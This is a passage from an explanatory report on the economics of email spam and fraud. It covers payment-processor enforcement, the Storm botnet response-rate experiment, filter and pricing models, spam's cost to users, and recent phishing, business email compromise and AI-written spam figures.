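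The scheme needed very little of the value chain that Levchenko and colleagues had described. The spammer had no website to keep online, no goods to ship and no acquiring bank that could close the account. Bitcoin keeps a public record of payments, from which Paquet-Clouston and colleagues concluded that one person or group probably controlled the money from most of the campaigns. But tracing the payments didn't prevent them. The researchers recommended that email providers concentrate on keeping the messages out of inboxes.

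Extortion spam became common more than six years after the complaints campaign began, and no study shows that the same people moved from selling pills to making threats. It would therefore be too simple to say that losing card payments pushed spammers into extortion. Cryptocurrency made extortion spam practical, but it didn't save the pill shops, whose customers still preferred cards.

Other scams also avoid merchant accounts. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (2025) describes fake shops in Japan that tell a buyer the item is out of stock and offer a refund through a payment app. The code they send instead transfers money from the buyer to the scammer. Japanese authorities counted about 5,500 cases and losses of more than 680 million yen, or roughly 124,000 yen per case.

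Payment companies can still block some of these routes. *ScamChatBot* (2024) gave PayPal 743 email addresses that scammers had used to collect money. PayPal found accounts for 163 of them and blocked 33 that behaved alike. Ten of the accounts were already using PayPal's cryptocurrency service.

### Lawful sellers who lost their payments

Card networks can cut off lawful businesses as well as counterfeiters, and they can do it without going to court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects that payment companies make these decisions under vague rules and private agreements with governments and industries.

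According to the EFF, card companies refused to process any online sales by regulated Canadian pharmacies that require a prescription, while unregulated ones kept taking cards by lying about their business. The miscoding that McCoy and colleagues found makes this plausible. A ban on a whole category is easy to enforce against pharmacies that describe themselves honestly, but dishonest ones can avoid it by registering as another type of business, such as a grocer.

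A dispute over video games in July 2025 raised the same objection. On 11 July the campaign group Collective Shout asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop processing payments for platforms that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. 404 Media reports that Steam, the large online games shop, banned "certain kinds of adult content" four days later and blamed payment companies. On 23 July the smaller shop Itch.io delisted every game labelled as adult, a much broader group than the campaigners had named.

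It was hard to tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it allowed all lawful purchases. Steam's owner, Valve, said that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against damaging the brand. PC Gamer noted that the removed games were legal in the United States, though perhaps not everywhere. A card network can set a broad rule and leave banks and processors to apply it cautiously, so a seller who wants to appeal may find that each company blames another.

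Critics object mainly to how payment companies decide what to refuse, and don't claim that the companies should ignore everything that passes through their systems. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* acknowledges that people had used some of the material that processors recently pushed out, including AI image generators on the website Civitai, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. After card networks cut off WikiLeaks and processors refused European sellers of horror films and sex toys, a European Parliament committee called in 2012 for objective rules on when the networks may refuse a business. The complaints against counterfeit software came closer to that standard, because each required a test purchase and the bank could contest it.

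### Payment controls in 2025 and 2026

Regulators now put similar pressure on payment processors that serve fraudsters. Much of this effort targets scams that reach people by telephone, pop-up warnings or social media, so it is better evidence about pressuring processors than about email spam.

In June 2025 the payment company Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over Restoro-Reimage, a tech support scheme that persuaded people to pay for computer repairs they didn't need. The FTC (2025) also required Paddle to screen and monitor its merchants. In September 2026 a Canadian processor, Nuvei, agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle an FTC case over accounts for several kinds of deceptive merchant, including Reimage. Nuvei had processed more than $30 million for Reimage between 2017 and 2023, according to GRC Report's *Nuvei to Pay $4.85 Million to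 Settle FTC Payment Processing Case*. Like 33Drugs, Reimage had used more than one route to the card networks.

The allegations against Nuvei show why a payment processor may not cut off fraudulent merchants. The FTC said Nuvei had accepted merchants that other processors or banks had dropped for fraud or too many disputed payments. *Nuvei agrees to monitoring, US$4.85M fine in FTC settlement* (Brownell, 2026) reports that employees had warned a senior executive about Reimage, and that the executive allegedly pressed them to increase its payments instead. Processors earn a fee on every sale, and risky merchants pay more. At a fee of 10 percent, which McCoy and colleagues gave as a possible rate for such merchants, $30 million in payments would bring in $3 million. At that rate, a $4.85 million settlement that also covers other merchants is a weak deterrent.

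Humboldt Merchant Services received a harsher penalty the same month. The FTC accused it of processing payments for more than 1,000 merchants that defrauded customers. Law360's *Humboldt To Pay FTC $12M Over 'Sham' Merchant Payment Biz* reports that Humboldt agreed to pay $12 million and accept a permanent ban on serving merchants with a higher risk of fraud. Unlike a fine alone, the ban removes one supplier from the market.

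Regulators also have to enforce old settlements. In May 2026, the FTC announced that a court in Nevada had found a payment processor and two of its executives in contempt of a 2015 order meant to keep them from handling payments for fraudulent merchants. The penalty was $6.5 million, according to National Law Review's *FTC Obtains $6.5 Million Contempt Sanction Against Payment Processor* (2026).

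Processors have reason to be more careful about new customers. PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) reports that a merchant's owners, previous processors and record of disputed payments can all affect whether it can accept cards. This history works like sender reputation in email. It makes it harder for a seller with a bad record to open a new account, and may do the same to an honest business whose customers often dispute payments.

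We can't tell from any of these settlements how much fraud the pressure prevented, and losses remain large. In *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, FTC commissioners Ferguson and Meador (2026) say Americans lost $10 billion or more in a single year to scam networks in Southeast Asia alone.

Card companies are also extending their checks to cryptocurrency. In October 2026 Mastercard introduced a risk-checking service for payments in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Extends Risk Capabilities to Stablecoin Payments* (2026), the service is meant to make these payments more secure. It can help only when a payment passes through a company that uses it, so it can't stop a victim from sending Bitcoin directly to an extortionist.

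## Why does spam persist, and what sets its level?

Spam persists because sending it is so cheap that one sale can pay for millions of ignored messages. Its level depends on how much spammers can earn and how much defenders are willing to spend to reduce it further.

### When a message pays

An extra message is worth sending if:

share delivered × response rate × margin > cost per message

The share delivered is the fraction of messages that get past the defences. The response rate is the fraction of delivered messages that lead to a sale, and the margin is what the spammer keeps from each sale. Filters and blocklists reduce the share delivered, botnet takedowns can raise the cost of sending, and payment interventions reduce the margin.

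Advertisers who use paper mail face the same condition, but their costs and response rates are very different. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that a paper mailing cost between $250 and $1,000 per thousand items and that about 2 percent of recipients responded. It puts the retail price of sending spam at just under $80 per million messages, at least 3,000 times cheaper per item. A spammer can therefore make money from a response rate far too low for paper mail to be profitable.

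### The Storm experiment

Nobody outside the business knew that response rate, because spammers don't publish their accounts. In the spring of 2008, Kanich and colleagues measured it by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet.

Most computers infected by Storm were "workers", which requested instructions from the operators' few command servers through other infected computers, called proxies. The proxies passed on message templates, address lists and web links. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies. When instructions for a pharmacy campaign came through, the researchers' software replaced the links to the spammers' shop with links to a copy they had built. The workers then sent the altered messages. The researchers argued that this was ethical because the same people would have received the same spam anyway, and those who clicked reached a harmless site.

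The copy looked like the real shop until the customer pressed "Checkout", which produced an error message. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders, all but one for "male-enhancement" products, were worth $2,731.88. That is one sale per 12.4 million messages and $7.86 per million. A spammer who paid the retail price for delivery would have spent about ten times what the customers did. The real gap was wider, because the affiliate programme that ran the shop probably kept about half of each sale. With the spammer's share at about $49 per order, the left side of the condition is:

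0.238 × 0.00000034 × $49 ≈ $0.000004 per message

The retail price was $0.00008 per message, so delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to break even.

Storm's operators kept advertising the pharmacy anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the operators were sending the spam for themselves and so didn't pay the retail price. The pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm's own software targeted almost the same mix of email domains, and both used addresses taken from infected computers. Storm's smaller campaigns did neither, so they may have been for paying customers. If the operators did own the pharmacy campaign, their main expense was writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed would cost about as much as employing two or three good programmers.

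The researchers had altered only about 1.5 percent of Storm's output. Scaled up to the whole botnet over a full year, the pharmacy campaign would bring in about $3.5 million, of which the affiliate programme would take half, leaving $1.75 million. That is a decent business for a small team, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that one IBM researcher had attributed to Storm.

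Storm could also replace its infected computers easily. In the same experiment, fake greeting cards offered a program to download, and the researchers had swapped that program for a harmless one. One person ran it for every 265,000 messages sent, far fewer messages than it took to make a sale. Kanich and colleagues estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers to the botnet each day.

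Few of the pharmacy's customers can have come from the big webmail companies. When the researchers had Storm send the same spam to test accounts, Hotmail let none into the inbox, Yahoo let through about 2 messages in 100,000, and Gmail let through about 7. Many smaller email domains, however, seemed to have no effective defences. Storm sent little spam to each, but together they made up a significant part of its audience.

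Kanich and colleagues called their results a single data point and "caution strongly" against using their rates in any other context. With only 28 sales, the true rate could have been a third lower or nearly 50% higher. Some visitors might have given up before paying, while others might have become repeat customers. Estimates for other spam also differ widely. Virus Bulletin's *How inbound traffic control improves spam filtering* (2008) assumed that a million pharmacy spam messages cost $100 to send and earned $5,000, more than 600 times what Storm's earned. The Storm experiment is good evidence that a campaign can keep going on a tiny response rate, but much weaker evidence of how profitable spam was in general.

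### How better filters can increase spam

Better filters can increase the amount of spam that people send, as a simple example from Virus Bulletin shows. A spammer earns $5,000 from a million messages when filters stop 90 percent of them. If filters improve to 95 percent, half as many messages get through, and the spammer must send two million to earn the same $5,000. The extra million costs only $100, so profit falls from $4,900 to $4,800 while the volume doubles. At these prices, filters would have to stop 99.8 percent of spam to make sending it unprofitable.

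But a spammer who could profitably send two million messages might have been doing so already. *Spam - solutions and their problems* (Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto, 2008) works out how many copies a profit-seeking spammer would choose to send to each person. If a filter stops each copy with probability q, the chance that at least one of n copies gets through is 1 − qⁿ. The spammer chooses n to make this as large as possible:

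profit per person = (1 − qⁿ) × R − c × n

Here R is the expected profit from reaching one person, before the cost of sending, and c is the cost of one message. Without a filter, one copy is enough. A filter may make a second copy worth sending, because it might get through if the first is blocked. Once the filter is good enough, however, each copy is so unlikely to get through that even the first isn't worth its cost.

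The table applies Eaton and colleagues' formula to their example in which one message costs 4 percent of R. The numbers are averages, so they can be fractions.

| Spam stopped by the filter | Copies sent per person | Copies that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | about 1 |
| 46% | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 96% | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 97% | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a mediocre filter makes things worse for everyone, including the people it protects. A filter that stops 90 percent of spam slightly reduces the amount that reaches inboxes, but mail servers have to process nine times as much. Spam volume collapses as the share stopped rises from 90 to 97 percent.

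When sending is cheaper, filters must stop a larger share of spam before its volume collapses. With Virus Bulletin's figures, a message costs only 0.2 percent of R, so volume would keep rising until filters stopped about 99.5 percent of spam, and would reach zero at 99.8 percent.

The model probably exaggerates the increase, because it assumes that the filter judges each copy independently. Real filters learn from what they have already seen, so each version of a message that a spammer sends can help the filter recognise the next one. Reshef and Solan (2005), in *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail*, acknowledge a similar weakness in their model. Their result is more cautious: people with a better filter always receive less spam than before, but the total sent may rise, and people who keep their old filters may receive more.

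Reshef and Solan also show why good filters for most people might not be enough to stop spam. In their model, spam stops when the expected income from the first message to a random person falls below the cost of sending it. That income depends on the average filter, because the spammer can't tell who has a good one. Suppose 90 percent of people have filters that let through 0.1 percent of spam, and the other 10 percent have filters that let through half. About 5 percent of spam gets through on average, nearly all of it to the people with weak filters. Making the good filters perfect would reduce a spammer's income by less than 2 percent. The unprotected domains in the Storm experiment may have kept spam profitable in this way.

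The history of spam fits these models but doesn't prove them. Spam's share of email rose through the 2000s while filters were improving, as the models predict for filters not yet good enough to make volume collapse. But botnets also made sending cheaper, which would have raised spam's share anyway. The steep fall after mid-2010 could mean that filters had become good enough, but the closure of the affiliate programme Spamit explains the timing better.

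### Why removing spammers doesn't remove spam

Anyone can become a spammer, and economists expect a business that anyone can enter to attract newcomers as long as it pays better than their other options. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* (Plice, Melville and Pavlov, 2009) applies this reasoning to spam. Spammers compete for the limited attention of people who read email, so each new spammer lowers the others' income. Newcomers stop arriving once spamming pays the average spammer no more than other work would.

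Plice and colleagues compare spamming to overfishing. A boat's owner keeps the whole value of an extra fish, while all the boats share the loss from a smaller stock, so together they catch too many. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) makes the same argument about phishing. *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012) quotes an essay that extends the argument to spam, which the essay calls a "relentless, low-profit struggle for the majority".

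If new spammers can enter freely, removing one spammer leaves more attention for the others, and the higher income draws in a replacement. Total spam falls only briefly unless the removal also makes spamming more expensive or less rewarding for newcomers. This is a plausible reason the Grum takedown had no lasting effect on total spam. Competition for attention is another reason better filters may not reduce volume, since a message that gets through reaches an emptier inbox and is more likely to be read.

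Free entry also rules out eradication in the strict sense, which requires that control measures can eventually stop. Smallpox could not return once the last chain of infection had ended, because each case had to come from an earlier one, but new spam can appear without any earlier spam. If filters became so good that nobody could make money from spam, the volume might fall to zero, but it would stay there only while the filters kept working. If people switched them off, even the first message would be profitable again, and somebody would send it.

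There were always some barriers to entry in spamming, however. A newcomer who paid the retail price for Storm's pharmacy campaign would have lost money, so Kanich and colleagues concluded that profitable spam needed a team able to run the whole operation. They found this encouraging, because a business with such thin margins might not survive a new defence. Even if the average profit was zero, a few skilled spammers could still do very well. If police or banks stop one of them, the replacements may have higher costs and send less spam. That could explain why spam stayed down longer after Spamit closed than after most botnet takedowns.

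Plice and colleagues therefore suggested making spam less rewarding for all spammers. Email providers could create huge numbers of fake accounts that receive spam and reply like interested customers. Spammers would waste messages on these accounts and have to spend money working out which replies came from real people. The researchers also criticised existing defences because spammers can easily find out which messages a public filter stops and which machines are on a blocklist.

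### Charging postage for email

The most direct way to make spam unprofitable is to raise the cost per message, as Bill Gates hoped to do in 2004. In both Reshef and Solan's model and Eaton and colleagues' model, a higher cost always reduces the total amount of spam sent, whereas better filters may increase it. Combining the two works well because a better filter lowers the charge needed to stop spam.

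The charge needed to deter a spammer could be tiny. A thousandth of a cent per message is $10 per million messages, more than the $7.86 per million that Storm's customers spent. But the spammer in Virus Bulletin's example would keep sending until the charge reached almost half a cent per message, about 500 times as much. A charge high enough to deter all spammers could be expensive for everyone else. In their 2004 slides, Laurie and Clayton put the cost of a one-cent charge at $91 billion a year, consistent with their estimate of 25 billion legitimate emails a day.

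Collecting the money would be difficult even if the charge were small. Mail servers worldwide would need a way to bill one another, and a spammer with a botnet could make the owners of the infected computers pay. Eaton and colleagues add that a charge on all email would stop some worthwhile messages, especially those that benefit the recipient more than the sender. For example, a volunteer who sends a free newsletter to thousands of people might stop. Eaton and colleagues also noted in 2008 that nobody had put any of these pricing schemes into practice.

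In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed another approach, which was to make senders use computing time by having their computers solve a puzzle for each message. The best-known version, Hashcash, requires the computer to find a string of characters that produces a certain number of zeros when run through a standard scrambling formula. The computer can find one only by trial and error, but the recipient can check it almost instantly. The string includes the recipient's address and the time, so the sender can't reuse it for other people.

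*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculates how hard the puzzle would have to be. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, so the puzzle had to allow at least that many while stopping spammers.

Laurie and Clayton first considered spammers who buy their own computers. Each machine would cost up to a dollar a day to run, and the spammer would want to earn another dollar from it. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per message, as they had in the past, 2,000 messages a day would be enough. Limiting a computer to that number would require puzzles that take 43 seconds each. The limit is 33 times what the average legitimate sender sends in a day, but spammers would buy machines that solved the puzzles up to four times faster than other people's, which would reduce the margin to about eight times.

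They then considered a case they thought more realistic, in which spammers use infected computers. If spammers controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail would mean limiting each to 250 messages a day. The puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes to solve, and the limit would be only about four times what the average computer sent.

People vary in how much email they send, which an average doesn't show. Laurie and Clayton examined the outgoing mail of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider on one weekday. The looser daily limit would have stopped 0.6 percent of them from sending some of their mail, and the stricter one 1.6 percent. Hourly limits would have affected more legitimate users, 5 percent under the looser limit and 13 percent under the stricter one. This is because many people switch on their computers shortly before they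 send mail, which leaves little time to solve puzzles, while a spammer's computer can solve them all night.

Processors have become much faster since then, but this doesn't make the idea workable, because legitimate senders and spammers use the same kind of machine, so infected computers have become faster too. Clayton repeated the point years later in a mailing-list post, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, arguing that puzzles can't separate the people who should be allowed to send email from the people who send spam.

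Exempting trusted senders from the puzzles would reduce the burden, but Laurie and Clayton expected such mixed schemes to be complicated and fragile. Email providers later adopted something similar without the puzzles. New senders must spend time building a reputation, while established senders have to do almost nothing extra.

### The level a defender would choose

The discussion so far has treated defences as fixed, with spammers responding to them. But defenders also choose how hard to fight spam, and a simple model shows why they might stop before eliminating it.

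Let x be the amount of spam that remains. Suppose that the harm it does is D × x, so each message does the same damage, and that control costs a/x, so halving the remaining spam doubles the cost of control. Then:

total cost = D × x + a/x

Removing a little more spam saves D per unit and adds a/x² per unit to the cost of control. Total cost is lowest where these two amounts are equal, at x = √(a/D).

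With a = 100 and D = 1, the best level is x = 10. Harm and control then cost 10 each, for a total of 20. Cutting spam to 5 or letting it rise to 20 would raise the total to 25, and cutting it to 1 would raise the total to 101. If each message did 100 times as much harm, so that D = 100, the best level would fall only to a tenth, x = 1, and the total cost would rise tenfold, to 200.

The best level of spam is also stable. Defenders can save money by adding control when spam rises above that level and by reducing control when spam falls below it. In this model, a sensible defender would accept that level as endemic.

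That result depends heavily on the cost of control. Because a/x grows without limit as x approaches zero, the best level in the model is never zero, however harmful spam is. If control instead costs a/(x + 2), removing the last message costs a finite amount. With a = 100, the best level is then 8 when D = 1, but zero when D is 25 or more. The case for zero would be stronger if control could stop once the spam was gone, as it did with smallpox, because a single effort would bring a permanent benefit.

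Graham had trouble with the last few percent of spam, which supports the assumption that control gets more expensive as spam approaches zero. But nobody has shown that the cost follows a/x exactly, and the evidence is weakest near zero, the part of the curve that determines whether to accept a little spam or aim for none.

The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of messages works fairly well for pill advertisements, which mostly waste a moment of each reader's time. It works badly for phishing, where harm varies far more between messages, and it would fail completely for a threat that could do catastrophic harm if even one instance survived.

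The model also treats a and D as constant, but they change. If spammers find a trick that makes control four times as expensive, the best level doubles. The amount of spam sent fell steeply after mid-2010 and then levelled off, though it reached a three-year high in early 2014. Since x is the spam that remains after control, the amount sent is only indirect evidence for testing the model. Still, it suggests that the level can be steady for a while and then shift a lot when conditions change.

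Finally, the model assumes that one defender bears both the harm and the cost of control. In practice, email providers pay for most of the filtering, while their users suffer much of the harm. A provider that counted only half of the harm would act as if D were 0.5 and leave about 14 units of spam instead of 10.

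## What does living with spam cost, and has the suppression held?

In 2012 two economists estimated that spam cost Americans almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times what spammers earned from it. Spam's share of email is now about half what it was in 2010, so by that measure the suppression has held. It looks weaker when measured in money, because Americans still report losing about $3 billion a year to one kind of email fraud, and larger frauds now start in texts, advertisements and social media.

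### The $20 billion estimate

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates the cost of spam, including the time people spend dealing with it and the technology that businesses and email providers need to cope with it.

To estimate the cost of lost time, Rao and Reiley counted only spam that gets past filters. They assumed that each message takes five seconds to deal with and valued an hour at $25, an average wage, so each one costs its reader about 3.5 cents. Their total of $14 billion a year implies about 400 billion such messages a year, or 1.1 billion a day.

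Technology added roughly $6.5 billion, a figure that covers both equipment and filtering without separating them. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes the paper's statement that email needed more than five times the server capacity it would have needed without spam. That is about what one would expect if four in five messages were spam and each took up the same capacity.

Rao and Reiley estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They relied on computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations, as Kanich and colleagues did with the Storm botnet. The costs cover only the United States, so including other countries' costs would raise the ratio of costs to revenue above 100 to 1.

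An earlier version of *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) compared spam with other activities that harm bystanders. Spam's ratio of harm to gain was about three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

### How firm is the figure?

The economist Joshua Gans discussed the paper at a conference and published his comments in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*. He asked other people how long they took to deal with a spam message and concluded that one second was more realistic than five, a change that alone removes more than half of the total.

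| | Five seconds per message | One second per message |
|---|---|---|
| Users' time | $14 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Technology | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Total | about $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| Cost per dollar of spam revenue | about $100 | about $47 |

Gans also doubted the technology figure, which was roughly equal to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec. The figure counts what businesses paid for protection without subtracting the security firms' profit, which passed from one company to another and used up no resources.

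Spam still looks extremely wasteful after these corrections. A ratio of 47 to 1 would put it above car theft, which is at about 33 to 1 if Reiley and Rao's comparison is right. But Gans put spammers' revenue at around $300 million, which lowers the ratio to 31 to 1, just below car theft. The estimate supports little beyond the claim that spam costs others far more than it earns spammers.

Rao and Reiley also asked what would happen if nobody invested in defences. Users would receive 100 times as much spam and lose more than $1 trillion worth of time a year. They didn't mean this literally, because people would give up on email long before then. Gans called the $8 billion to $20 billion the price of open email, which lets strangers write to each other. A closed system that accepted messages only from approved contacts would avoid most of this cost, but a new customer or a long-lost friend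 couldn't get through.

There seems to be no later estimate of the same scope, but Google's figures allow a rough update for Gmail. Google said in 2022 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malicious software, and in 2023 that it was stopping nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both are right, at most about 15 million a day reached inboxes. At 3.5 cents each, they would cost users about $190 million a year. Gmail is only one provider, and Google can't count spam that neither its filter nor its users recognised. Even so, the gap between $190 million and Rao and Reiley's $14 billion suggests that people now lose much less time to spam.

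### Costs outside the total

Missed mail is the most obvious omission from the $14 billion figure. Rao told Wood (2012), in *The surprising economics of spam*, that spam wastes people's time because they have to clear it out of their inboxes and because filters sometimes misplace legitimate messages. As Gans describes the figure, it covers only the time spent clearing inboxes.

The section on filters gives the example of someone who misses about 11 wanted messages a year. If losing one is ten times as bad as receiving a spam message, as Graham thought, the 11 cost less than $4. If it is 99 times as bad, as a threshold of 0.99 implies, they cost about $38. Deleting one spam message a day costs about $13 a year on Rao and Reiley's assumptions. Missed mail could therefore be a small part of the total cost or the largest part, depending on how much worse it is to lose a wanted message than to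 receive spam, which nobody has measured well.

Running a mail server has also become harder for small operators. Suppose a sports club wants to run its own. It can't use a member's home connection, because the internet provider probably blocks outgoing mail and the address is probably on Spamhaus' Policy Block List. It can rent a machine, but the address may have a bad record from an earlier customer. It then has to set up SPF and DKIM correctly. Even then, it may send too few messages to build a good reputation, and if Gmail puts its newsletter in the spam folder, Google considers requests for help only from bulk senders. These rules all have sensible purposes, but together they give the club a strong reason to pay a large provider instead. The burden is hard to measure because there is no record of the clubs that tried and gave up.

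While these defences were developing, the market share of the three biggest webmail companies rose from 55 percent in 2006 to nearly 85 percent in 2012. Reiley and Rao argue that economies of scale in stopping spam contributed to this. A provider with hundreds of millions of users sees each new campaign early and collects far more spam reports than a small one, so its filter improves faster, which attracts more users. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because Gmail also offered much more free storage than its rivals when it started, and it opened to everyone only in 2007.

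The concentration of email among a few companies gives them great influence over who can reach whom. When Google and Yahoo announced new rules for bulk senders, businesses around the world had to comply. Mistakes by these companies also affect more people, as Microsoft's faulty update did in November 2026.

Gans suspected that some of the companies fighting spam were not eager for it to disappear. Security firms sell protection against it, and good filters give the big webmail companies an advantage over small competitors. Gans concluded that these companies had an incentive to fight spam only as far as their users demanded it. Microsoft's conduct is some evidence against the strongest version of this suspicion, because it went to court to shut down Rustock and then helped to clean the infected computers, which benefited its competitors' customers as much as its own.

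### Has the volume stayed down?

Spam was about 88 percent of all email in 2010. In 2017 Google's Andy Wen wrote that 50 to 70 percent of the messages Gmail received were spam, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. Kaspersky (2026) put the worldwide share at 44.99 percent in 2025.

Spam's share of email fell by about half, from 88 to 45 percent, but the number of spam messages servers handle for every wanted one fell much further, from more than seven to about 0.8. If every message took up the same server capacity, email would now need a little under twice the capacity it would need without spam, down from more than eight times.

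The number of spam messages fell along with their share of email, so growth in wanted mail doesn't fully explain the falling share. Van Eeten and colleagues cite Symantec's count, which dropped from 6 trillion spam messages a month at the peak to just below 1 trillion by 2012, then stayed at about that level. Most of the improvement therefore came within a few years, and the long period since has been spent maintaining it.

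The number of recorded phishing attacks is also steady, though high. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* from APWG, an industry group that collects phishing reports, recorded 3.8 million attacks in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024. The quarterly total fell from 1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025 to about 853,000 in the fourth.

Some of that fall may not be real. APWG saw the number of spam campaigns drop 45 percent in a single quarter, and explained that email systems were stopping users from forwarding phishing messages to it and similar organisations. Filters that block dangerous messages to users also tend to block the copies users try to send to investigators, so better protection can make the remaining threat harder to count.

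Kaspersky sees only the mail that its products scan, and Google sees only Gmail's, so none of these figures comes from a neutral census. But the claim that spam volume has stayed far below its peak doesn't depend on any one of them. It would be false only if all of them were badly wrong in the same direction.

### Fewer messages, larger losses

The number of messages is a poor guide to harm. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the email security company Barracuda Networks on spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. Spear phishing made up only 0.1 percent of phishing emails but was linked to 66 percent of data breaches. A defender could therefore stop 99.9 percent of phishing emails and still miss all the spear phishing. If all the breaches came from phishing, a tailored email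 would be about 1,900 times as likely as a generic one to lead to a breach.

Business email compromise is the most expensive form of email fraud. A criminal takes over or imitates the email account of someone the victim deals with, such as a manager, a supplier or a lawyer, and asks for a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists this fraud separately from ordinary phishing.

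| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Average per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| Business email compromise complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

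Phishing complaints fell by more than a third in two years, while the average loss grew eighteenfold. This fits the idea that volume fell while harm rose, but if people who had lost nothing stopped reporting phishing, the average would rise even if the attacks hadn't changed. The FBI's category also includes deceptive texts and phone calls, so not all of these losses began with an email.

Business email compromise involves about 14 times as much money, but its growth has slowed. Total losses rose by only 3 percent over the two years, and the average loss fell.

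Losses have clearly grown over a longer period. In 2015, Americans and others reported losing about $1 billion to all internet crime, according to the FBI. Ten years later, they reported losing three times that much to business email compromise alone, although spam was no more common. Some of the increase reflects inflation and better reporting. The FBI counts complaints, not messages, so its data can't be used to calculate the loss per message, but the evidence supports the view that a smaller volume of spam now carries costlier fraud.

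The best defence against such a message may come after it has fooled someone. In March 2025 a property buyer in Missouri received emailed payment instructions that appeared to come from the company handling the purchase, and sent more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account. The FBI asked the bank to freeze the account. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank was able to recall it. The freeze worked much like a blocklist, but for a bank account.

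### Abuse outside email

The largest losses in the FBI's figures come from frauds that often don't use email. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, more than twice as much as phishing and business email compromise combined. A scammer usually makes contact through a text message, a social media site, an advertisement or a dating app, and then moves the conversation to a messaging service. Over weeks or months, the scammer persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment site that shows imaginary profits.

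Other frauds that rely on calls and texts are also growing. Complaints about criminals posing as government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses nearly doubled to $798 million. Tech support fraud, which typically starts with a phone call or pop-up warning, cost $2.1 billion.

Defences have followed scams into texts, phone calls and advertising. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes software, now available in more than 20 countries, that checks texts for signs of a scam, and a similar feature for phone calls. Google also blocked more than 8.3 billion ads and suspended around 25 million advertisers' accounts in 2025, according to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* (2026). Matt Seitz of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the Associated Press (2026) that the contest over fraudulent ads was heading towards "just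 AI versus AI", because people couldn't manage the volume directly.

It is hard to say how much of this was displaced from email. Some spammers did turn to fake social media accounts after 2010, but many of today's investment scams come from criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour and may never have sent spam. Texts and social media would have attracted fraud anyway once billions of people used them. The FBI also sorts losses by type of fraud, not by how the criminal made contact, so its tables don't show each channel's share.

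Displacement within email is easier to see. Filters inspect links, so some criminals now put the link in a QR code, a square barcode that the recipient scans with a phone. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025*, the email security company Mimecast found 716,306 different malicious QR codes in one quarter of 2025, 13 percent more than in the quarter before. Scanning the code also moves the victim from a work computer to a phone, which may have weaker protection.

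Others leave out the link. A message may only ask whether the recipient is at their desk, and the fraud begins when they reply. Such conversational attacks made up 18 percent of malicious email in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*. Tools that check links and attachments have little to examine in these messages, which resemble the short, bland spam that Graham worried about in 2003.

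### How much spam does AI write?

Graham thought rewriting a sales pitch in neutral language would require AI. By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of the business email compromise messages in a large collection that Barracuda supplied and studied with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago.

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a language model wrote a particular email. The researchers therefore calibrated three programs that detect AI-written text on messages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Almost none of those messages could have come from a language model, so the researchers could measure how often each program wrongly flagged human writing. All three programs then found a steady rise in AI-written messages after the release. The 51 percent figure is a cautious estimate from the most precise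 of the three.

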